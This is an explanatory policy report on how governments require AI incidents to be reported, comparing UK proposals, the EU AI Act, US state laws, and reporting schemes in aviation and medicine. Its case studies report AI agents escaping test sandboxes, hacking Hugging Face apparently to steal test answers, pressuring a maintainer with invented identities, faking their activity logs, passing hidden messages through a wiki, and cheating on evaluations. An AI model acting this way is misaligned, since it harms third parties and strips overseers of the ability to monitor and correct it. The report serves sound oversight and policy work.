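# Reporting AI incidents to governments

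## What AI incident reporting is, and the 2024 proposal for a UK system

AI incident reporting is the practice of telling a public authority that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. A reporting regime is the set of rules and channels that determine who must report, which events trigger a report, how fast it must arrive, and what the authority does with it. Aviation and medicine have had such regimes for decades, and the European Union and a few US states have begun to write them for AI. As of early December 2026, the United Kingdom had no general duty to report AI incidents, though a bill then before Parliament could create part of one.

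A case from July 2026 shows the steps in reporting an incident. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced AI models, was checking how well AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) could mount cyberattacks. It had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. On 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Investigators then found that agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the agents had also invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. By 6 August AISI had published its findings and the corrective actions under way.

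AISI was operator, reporter and investigator at once, and it chose to publish. Usually different parties have these roles. A company or a hospital sees that something has gone wrong and sends a first notice to the authority. The authority sorts notices by urgency, warns others who run the same system, and investigates the most important cases. Once the cause is clear, the developer corrects the model, the operator withdraws it, or the regulator changes a rule.

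An incident can be reported only if someone notices it. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who argued that mandatory reporting will have little effect unless organisations can see what their agents are doing in real time. Baker gave the example of an OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, a case that took months to come to light.

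### Incidents, near misses and hazards

The most widely used definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that sets common standards for policy. Its 2024 text, which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, give in full, describes an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm:

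- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption to the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Under this definition, nothing has to malfunction, so a deepfake from a tool that works as designed can qualify as an incident. However, the harm must actually have happened.

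A tool that ranks hospital patients by urgency might put a man with a heart attack near the bottom. If the delay harms him, that is an incident. If a nurse spots the error in time, it is a near miss, which the definition does not cover. If an engineer finds the flaw before the tool is used on any patient, it is a hazard. TechUK's *OECD incident report* (2024) gives the OECD's definition of hazards as events or circumstances that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The near miss fits this awkwardly, because the phrase refers to harm that may still happen and the nurse has already prevented it. The OECD also has two categories more severe than an incident. The first is a serious incident, and the second is an "AI disaster", which disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

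Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that "did or could have caused harm". Under the OECD's narrower wording, the hospital has no incident to report until the nurse misses the error.

### What public databases can and cannot do

Anyone can already look up AI incidents in public databases. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor scans reputable news media for reports of harm. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also take submissions from the public, and both include events that only might have caused harm.

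One reason is that an event enters these collections only if somebody outside the organisation notices it and thinks it worth reporting. The collections also have few resources. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, described databases that in 2024 relied mainly on citizens' reports, volunteer data entry and irregular donations.

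Finding causes is harder. Sidhu and colleagues explain that an investigator needs to know how users interacted with the system, what actions an agent took, and whether anyone had changed its task or permissions. The investigator also needs the organisation's own records of design changes after launch, safeguards, and who approved what. Journalists rarely get any of this. The AI Incident Database's page *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* draws on published reports for its account of AISI's July case. Because AISI chose to publish details, the page can include that the agents "reportedly" took 19 unsanctioned actions from 26 July, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

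Public reports catch things that companies miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, raised 38.3% of the incidents. This supports letting the public report to an official channel too, although their reports would not supply the missing logs.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposal

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a British think tank that works on extreme risks. It released Tommy Shaffer Shane's paper *AI incident reporting* before the general election of July 2024, hoping the next government would take up the idea, as Verdict's *New report calls for UK government to implement greater AI safety incident* noted. Shaffer Shane addressed the paper to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was then responsible for AI policy.

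The proposal was meant to fit the UK's existing approach, in which regulators deal with AI in their own fields. Shaffer Shane gave reporting three purposes. First, it would let government monitor how AI causes harm in real use, so that it could correct its rules. Second, it would help coordinate the response to major incidents where speed matters, and later investigations could provide lessons for other sectors. Third, it would give the AI Safety Institute (AISI's name at the time) and the government's AI risk unit early warning of larger harms.

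Without such a system, the paper argued, DSIT would lack sight of four kinds of incident:

- failures in highly capable foundation models (general models on which many products rest), such as discrimination or agents that pursue the wrong aims;
- failures in the government's own use of AI, such as wrongly stopped benefits, miscarriages of justice or mismarked exams;
- misuse, for instance in disinformation campaigns or work on biological weapons;
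- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, where people place deep trust in a system that holds much of their personal data. The example was a Belgian man whom a chatbot encouraged to end his life in 2023.

The proposal had three parts. The government should first create a system for reporting incidents in its own public services, perhaps by expanding the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), under which public bodies publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. It should also commission regulators and consult experts to find the most worrying gaps. Finally, DSIT should build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database.

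The paper opens by stating that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014, a figure taken from the OECD's database. The incidents in that total vary widely in kind and scale. Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank* cited a government algorithm that wrongly flagged about 200,000 people for possible benefit fraud, a fake video of Keir Starmer, and Network Rail's use of facial recognition on passengers. Digital Watch's *CLTR urges UK government to create formal system for managing AI misuse* added the inaccurate pictures of Second World War soldiers that Google's Gemini model had produced.

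The figure is decent evidence that AI goes wrong often and in many different ways. It doesn't give a rate of failure, because it doesn't include a count of the systems in use, and it doesn't show causes. A rise in the figure could reflect more press interest as easily as more harm. The case for official reporting depends on how many events never reached a newspaper, which the figure can't show.

### Why start with government, and why a central body?

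Shaffer Shane called public-sector reporting "low-hanging fruit", and there are good practical reasons for it. Ministers can tell departments to report without passing a law. Departments hold, or can demand under contract, the records that outside databases lack. The people affected also can't switch to another provider, since a claimant cannot take a benefits claim to a different department.

A reporting form for civil servants has two weaknesses. First, departments have a reason not to report their own failures, because doing so embarrasses their minister, and the proposal left open whether the public would ever see the reports. Second, the form will pick up little of what worried Shaffer Shane about the most capable models, because most of that happens inside companies or among their customers.

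A central body is needed to compare incidents across sectors, because each sector regulator would see only the failures in its own field. A medical regulator would hear about a faulty diagnostic device and a financial regulator about a faulty credit model, but a companion chatbot may fall under no regulator. If a general-purpose model failed in the same way in a clinic, a bank and a school, three regulators might each have a single case and never compare them. Digital Watch likened the proposed hub to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which investigates aircraft accidents in the UK.

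Ekaterina Almasque, an investor at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, told Computing that the proposal made sense but that the comparison with aviation had limits. Almasque argued that AI will spread into every sector, so tracking every incident will be harder and could create too much red tape for everyone. That would be a serious objection to a hub that took in everything from the first day, but the pilot that Shaffer Shane described would start with the most urgent gap and only eventually collect reports from all the regulators. In the United States, CSET proposed a federated system in 2024, in which separate bodies gather reports to a common standard. The two designs are similar in this respect, because a hub fed by regulators also needs reports in a common form to match one case with another.

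### What the UK has done since

The visible progress on the government's own AI is within individual departments. *Report an AI incident*, a page for staff at the environment department, Defra, tells them to report first and investigate later, and promises no penalty for reports made in good faith. But the incidents it lists mostly concern data: personal details typed into an AI tool, sensitive text pasted into a public chatbot, or a tool with unauthorised access to files. These are quite different from an incident in which someone's benefit is wrongly stopped. The government's main statement on AI risk in autumn 2026, made by AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, did not mention the ATRS.

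Parliamentary committees have produced the nearest thing to the review of gaps. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) listed fragmented regulation among the problems with existing protections. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) named the absence of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

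Capacity has grown more, though not in the form Shaffer Shane proposed. AISI now has more than 100 technical specialists. A ministerial answer of March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described how AISI's work with developers lets information reach government. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will disclose an incident. In October Narayan announced plans to work with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre on how government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The minister's statement came from the Cabinet Office, so a proposal written for DSIT may now need a different department to take it on.

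AISI also funds something close to an incident database, the Loss of Control Observatory, which CLTR runs. It collects cases in which AI systems ignore instructions, deceive users or escape their control. It logged more than 300 in July 2026, nearly twice June's number, according to *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor. The year's total had passed 1,600 by the time Eastern Eye (2026) covered the observatory. In 2024 Shaffer Shane wanted government to stop learning of new harms from the news, but one of its better sources is now this observatory, which depends on people posting about incidents on X. Most of this year's cases came from software developers, and the observatory's staff think the count is too low. The summer's jump might be due to worse behaviour, more use of agents or simply more posting.

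In September 2025, CLTR published a report on AI emergencies, which Nathan Gevao summarised for the law firm Burges Salmon in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The report proposed a framework modelled on UK biological security, with four objectives: anticipating threats, preventing them, preparing for them and responding. It also went further than the 2024 paper. AI companies would have a legal duty to report serious incidents to government, whereas the immediate steps proposed in 2024 began with the public sector. CLTR thought the UK lacked the powers to step in during a crisis, and proposed giving ministers emergency powers to demand information from the companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to a model. The 2024 summary had said little about what a government could do after receiving an urgent report.

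CLTR had intended these ideas for a promised AI bill, but the bill that has progressed is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and water. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) raised the possibility of using it to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. An amendment followed on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help government learn how AI cyber incidents occur and prevent repeats, with the detail left to later regulations and consultation.

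Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and sanction those that refuse. Smith also argued that it was introduced too late for proper scrutiny, and feared it would slow access to new models, citing research in which companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK compared with the US. The complaint about scrutiny is hard to dismiss because so much is left to later regulations. The 7% figure predates the clause, so it is weak evidence of what the clause would do.

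The bill was not yet law in early December, and the Lords were due to take it up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). As it stood, the bill would require regulated organisations to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a qualifying cyber incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, even for some security breaches that had not yet disrupted a service. This duty would cover an AI agent breaking into a hospital's network, but not a benefits algorithm wrongly accusing a claimant or a chatbot encouraging a suicide, because neither breaches network security.

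## Which events must be reported, and how fast

The reporting threshold is the test for whether a company must tell an authority about an event. It largely determines what a government will learn, since few companies volunteer bad news when the law doesn't require it. Most AI laws require a report only after harm has happened. This test is fairly simple to apply, but it means authorities are first notified after the damage is done, and events serious enough to meet the highest thresholds would be in the news anyway.

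### The European Union and China

The EU AI Act has two reporting duties, and both use one definition. Under Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
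- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A near miss does not count as a serious incident, and some actual failures may not count either. Read literally, "irreversible" excludes a blackout that engineers fix by the evening. DLA Piper noted that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised the confusion.

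*Article 73* of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which are those with uses the Act lists as risky, such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) must report an incident to the market surveillance authority (the national product regulator) of the country where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it finds that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident.

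A provider must report a death within ten days, even if it only suspects that the system was to blame. It has two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. A provider that doesn't yet have the facts may send an incomplete report and finish it later. Makers of AI medical devices report this way only for breaches of fundamental rights, because EU device law has its own reporting system for injuries.

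Under the Act as adopted, the reporting duty in Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the core rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Those rules include the ones that define which systems are high-risk, and without them the reporting duty would cover few systems.

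The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of August 2025 for guidance on the duty. It published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). As the law firm A&O Shearman read the draft, only violations that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale count, such as credit scoring that shuts out people who live in certain places. Wrongly refusing one applicant a loan would not count. Yet the first aim in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is an early warning system that would let authorities spot harmful patterns. If companies only have to report large-scale harm, authorities will mostly learn about patterns that are already well established.

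The second duty falls on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act doesn't set a number of days, but the voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply, does. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the Code's limits as five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

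By Wei and Heim's count, only China and the EU had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services require a provider that finds illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The model's output therefore triggers the duty to report, whether or not anyone was harmed.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have written reporting duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 draws the line at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

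1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

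"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

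Only the fourth category can require a report before anyone is hurt. The law sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same four categories but set shorter deadlines. New York gives developers 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Illinois, the 72 hours start when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

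| Law | Events | Deadline | Recipient | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 2 August 2026 as adopted; Commission proposed a delay to the high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incidents with general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; under the Code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
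| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | 1 January 2027 |
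| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | State emergency management agency and attorney general; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | 1 January 2027 |

### The Hugging Face breach under state law

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sealed test environment and switched off the filters that normally block such work. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

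The incident doesn't fit three of the state categories. The first and third require death or bodily injury, and there was neither, although "loss of control" is a fair description of what happened. The harm was also far below the second category's threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

For the fourth, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, took the wording apart. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found doubt at every step:

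- **Deception of the developer.** The models got round restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which might count. They might also have simply used every means available, and in July nobody outside knew whether they had tried to hide it.
- **Outside a test designed to provoke it.** OpenAI's test was meant to bring out hacking skill on a set task in a closed environment. It was not meant to bring out an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
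- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with limited financial harm and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties.

Evidence on the first point has since become stronger. The research organisation METR reported in late August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. The third point remains the main obstacle. A regulator could point out that these models carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and escaped their developer's control, which are two of the statute's three routes to catastrophe, but they did not do so on the scale the statute requires.

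California's officials read the law differently. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, before METR's findings came out, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident that involves them. That limit is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the main complaint. The state's reporting law for advanced AI did not require anyone to tell the state about what Arnold and Llerena called the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public.

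California's law also covers the fourth category, and it excludes only tests designed to get a model to deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the gap. It said the law covered only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and expressly excluded the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that earlier, tougher bill in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has now asked for a stronger SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

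A spokesperson for Newsom defended SB 53 as a law designed to be updated as threats change. The law requires a yearly review of the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine the companies it covers. That review does not have to include the definition of "critical safety incident", which is the one that failed here.

### The same breach under EU law

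The EU's list of harms is much wider than California's, but the Act may not cover unreleased models. It exempts research, testing and development of models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Article 55 applies only once a provider has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model. On this reading, the Act did not require OpenAI to report.

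The contrary argument starts from the exemption's exception for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not plan a real-world test, but its models attacked a real company's servers. The Commission told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might alone count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge case by case. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise argued that models never released to the public may fall under the Act. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes into the real world.

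Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that the Commission's case-by-case approach did not give legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be as broad as some fear.

Even if the Act applies, the breach had to be reported only if it was "serious". It killed nobody and did not obviously disrupt critical infrastructure, so it would have to qualify as serious harm to property, or as a violation of rights if the models took personal data. In July it was unclear whether they had. The Code of Practice fits better because it sets a deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to models the Act does not cover. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI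 told the AI Office about the breach anyway, so no court or regulator has had to decide whether it was obliged to.

The Commission may yet have to take a position on the exemption. In October it sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A case on that ground would test how far the exemption extends, but it might do little to clarify when a company has to report.

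### The German wiki, where nobody could show harm

A less clear-cut case than the Hugging Face intrusion began in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki. They used it for two months to pass messages to one another, producing about 18,000 posts. They stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm. Outside researchers discovered the incident, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, calling it a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents pursued something their developer did not intend. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that the company's leadership had known for weeks by then.

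None of the four harms in Article 3(49) clearly fits. As The Next Web pointed out, unintended behaviour without a concrete consequence has no obvious reporting deadline. OpenAI nevertheless filed an incident report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The date matters because "without undue delay" is the only time limit the Act itself sets.

OpenAI, however, sent no formal report about another security incident, known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv added that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an event must be to require a report. This uncertainty leaves the company largely to decide what it formally reports to the regulator.

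### Where to set the threshold

The best argument for a low reporting threshold comes from medicine. Health services in England sent roughly two million reports a year to the country's former national patient-safety system, and about seven in ten described events that caused no harm. A rule requiring reports only of harmful events would have excluded most of those reports, including many about errors that could injure later patients.

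It also takes many people to read two million reports a year. AI could produce a similar number, because models often misbehave in small ways. Arnold and Llerena recount METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every attempt required a report, an agency with a few specialists would struggle to find the important ones.

Vague thresholds have a different fault, which is that the company itself decides whether they have been met. Under US federal law, a car maker must notify the safety regulator within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect. For years General Motors staff classed an ignition switch that could cut the engine while the car was moving as a problem of "customer convenience". The company began its recall only in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. Under California's fourth category,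 a developer must similarly first decide whether its own model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, and even an honest developer may not know for weeks.

Arnold and Llerena point out that the law requires a company to know, before it reports, the things that a report is supposed to help establish. They would instead require companies to report the events most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. These are events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Deception and loss of control would be enough to trigger a report, but no longer necessary. The Hugging Face breach would qualify easily, and the wiki probably would too.

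They also want the reporting duty to cover models used inside the company. Developers are usually the first to use their strongest models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have, and outsiders are unlikely to notice when something goes wrong. California law already covers internal use in principle, since the state's reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved it. The problem in California is the list of reportable events, while in the EU it is the exemption.

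There is a serious case for exempting some internal tests from reporting. Developers run dangerous tests to find dangerous behaviour, and a company that must report every bad result has a reason to test less. SB 53's exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception is a sensible response, and a wider reporting duty could keep a version of it. The exemption makes sense when a model hacks a dummy server as instructed, because the developer was testing for that behaviour, but not when it hacks somebody else's server, because that goes beyond the test and the victim has an interest in the government knowing.

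Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden on companies by keeping most reports short and allowing more time to file them. The reports that states already require need little more than a date and a brief summary, so covering more events would add little work, and lawmakers could keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. Only the most serious events need a response within hours. For the rest, a company could send a brief notice and then a fuller account once it has dealt with the problem, or group events into periodic reports. The law could also let companies anonymise and combine reports, so that looking hard for problems doesn't count against them.

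This addresses the burden on companies better than the burden on the agency, which still has to read the reports. "Unexpected" is also an unreliable test, because a developer that has watched its models cheat many times can say it expected the next attempt. Arnold and Llerena partly accept this. They think some events will matter less once people understand them, and they would let an agency adjust the list.

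Reporting rules would be clearer if they were triggered by a model reaching a network its developer had closed to it, or entering someone else's system without permission, rather than by surprise alone. A company can check for either event in its logs within a day or two, without first deciding what the model intended. For less urgent cases, legislators could add a list of such events to a summary that California already requires. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

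## Who reports and who receives the report, with lessons from aviation and medicine

A government may collect incident reports to learn why systems fail or to hold somebody responsible. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries and found that few do both, because the two aims call for opposite designs. Learning depends on people volunteering mistakes that nobody else saw, which they are unlikely to do if the body receiving the report can fine them. Holding somebody responsible requires names, evidence and penalties. A government that wants both may therefore need two systems, with different bodies receiving the reports.

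### How aviation divides the work

Three bodies handle incident reports and investigations in UK aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and their employers must report listed safety events to the Civil Aviation Authority, the regulator, normally within 72 hours. Anyone who wants to keep their name from the regulator or their employer can write to CHIRP, the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme, an independent charity whose aviation scheme began in 1982. CHIRP's staff know who the reporter is, but they raise the problem with the airline or regulator without giving the name, and they publish anonymised accounts. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates accidents and serious incidents to prevent future ones, and does not assign blame or liability.

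The American system was set up after a crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the work to NASA, which does not regulate airlines.

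The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what happened. The reporter's name and contact details go on a detachable strip.
2. Safety analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. If it describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing runway marking, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the reporter.
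3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter. It keeps no record of the name and can add the anonymised report to a public database.
4. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, the reporter can produce the strip as proof. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent, the report went in within ten days, and the reporter has no violation in the previous five years.

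The last step is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who report in good faith. It does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. The promise gives pilots a reason to report honest mistakes quickly.

According to Wei and Heim, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has provided safety information that no other source had. They attribute this success to NASA's independence, the limits on enforcement, and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the system's design.

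### Medicine relies on manufacturers

In medicine the regulator itself receives the reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives drug makers 15 days to report a serious side effect that is not on the label. Makers of medical devices usually have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again, so they must report some near misses. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries involving devices. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily to the FDA's MedWatch programme. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the MedWatch database come from device manufacturers, which are legally required to report.

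The UK set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Health workers and patients can report a suspected side effect to the medicines regulator without proving the cause, and companies are legally required to report. The scheme also covers medical devices, including AI software that counts as a device. A British doctor who sees an AI diagnostic tool miss a tumour can therefore report it through an official scheme, but a teacher or benefits adviser with a faulty AI tool has nowhere official to report it.

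Regulators can run schemes for reporting side effects because a doctor who reports one is usually reporting a fault in somebody else's product, whereas a pilot who reports flying at the wrong height is admitting a mistake. An AI developer that reports its own agent escaping a test is in a similar position to the pilot, while a hospital that reports a fault in a model it bought is closer to the doctor.

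Voluntary reporting in medicine misses most incidents. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies from 12 countries found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported, and underreporting was often high even for serious reactions. CSET also found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

Even so, a small number of reports can be enough to reveal a problem. The United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, in August 1998. By July 1999, the national vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies. Officials suspended the vaccine, later studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. The reports stood out because the condition was rare and usually appeared soon after the dose.

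The heart drug practolol, which went on sale in Britain in 1970, shows how the same kind of system can fail. It damaged some patients' eyes and skin, but hardly any doctors connected the damage with the drug until specialists published their findings in the mid-1970s. Doctors then reported many earlier cases.

Some AI harms will be as hard to recognise as those of the drug practolol. A company's security staff may trace an attack by an agent that breaks into its servers, but someone wrongly refused a loan may never learn that a model was involved, and a family may take months to connect a relative's decline with a chatbot. Even with a good reporting form, reports from the public will be a poor guide to how common such hard-to-recognise harms are.

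### Would these systems work for AI?

The ASRS model has not worked well even on the railways. The US rail regulator set up a close copy, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, and also had NASA run it. By 2022 only 23 of about 800 US railroads had joined, according to figures Wei and Heim cite, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. After a freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, the largest freight railroads promised to join. They then argued with the unions over whether they could still discipline some workers who reported. Having NASA run the system was not enough when employers would not give up that power.

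Wei and Heim doubt that AI would do better. Developers compete fiercely and already hold back details of their models and training data. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes in partnership with trade unions, which barely exist in AI. Aviation is also one industry, whereas general-purpose models can cause harm in almost any. The FAA's close relationship with airlines has helped its programmes, but a similar relationship with AI companies could let them capture their regulator.

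Anonymity would also be harder to protect than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a few frontier developers, and an account of an unusual escape might identify the company and even the team. Removing contact details would not solve this and would prevent investigators from asking questions. Confidential reporting allows follow-up because the receiver knows the reporter's name but keeps it secret, though it requires a receiver that staff trust.

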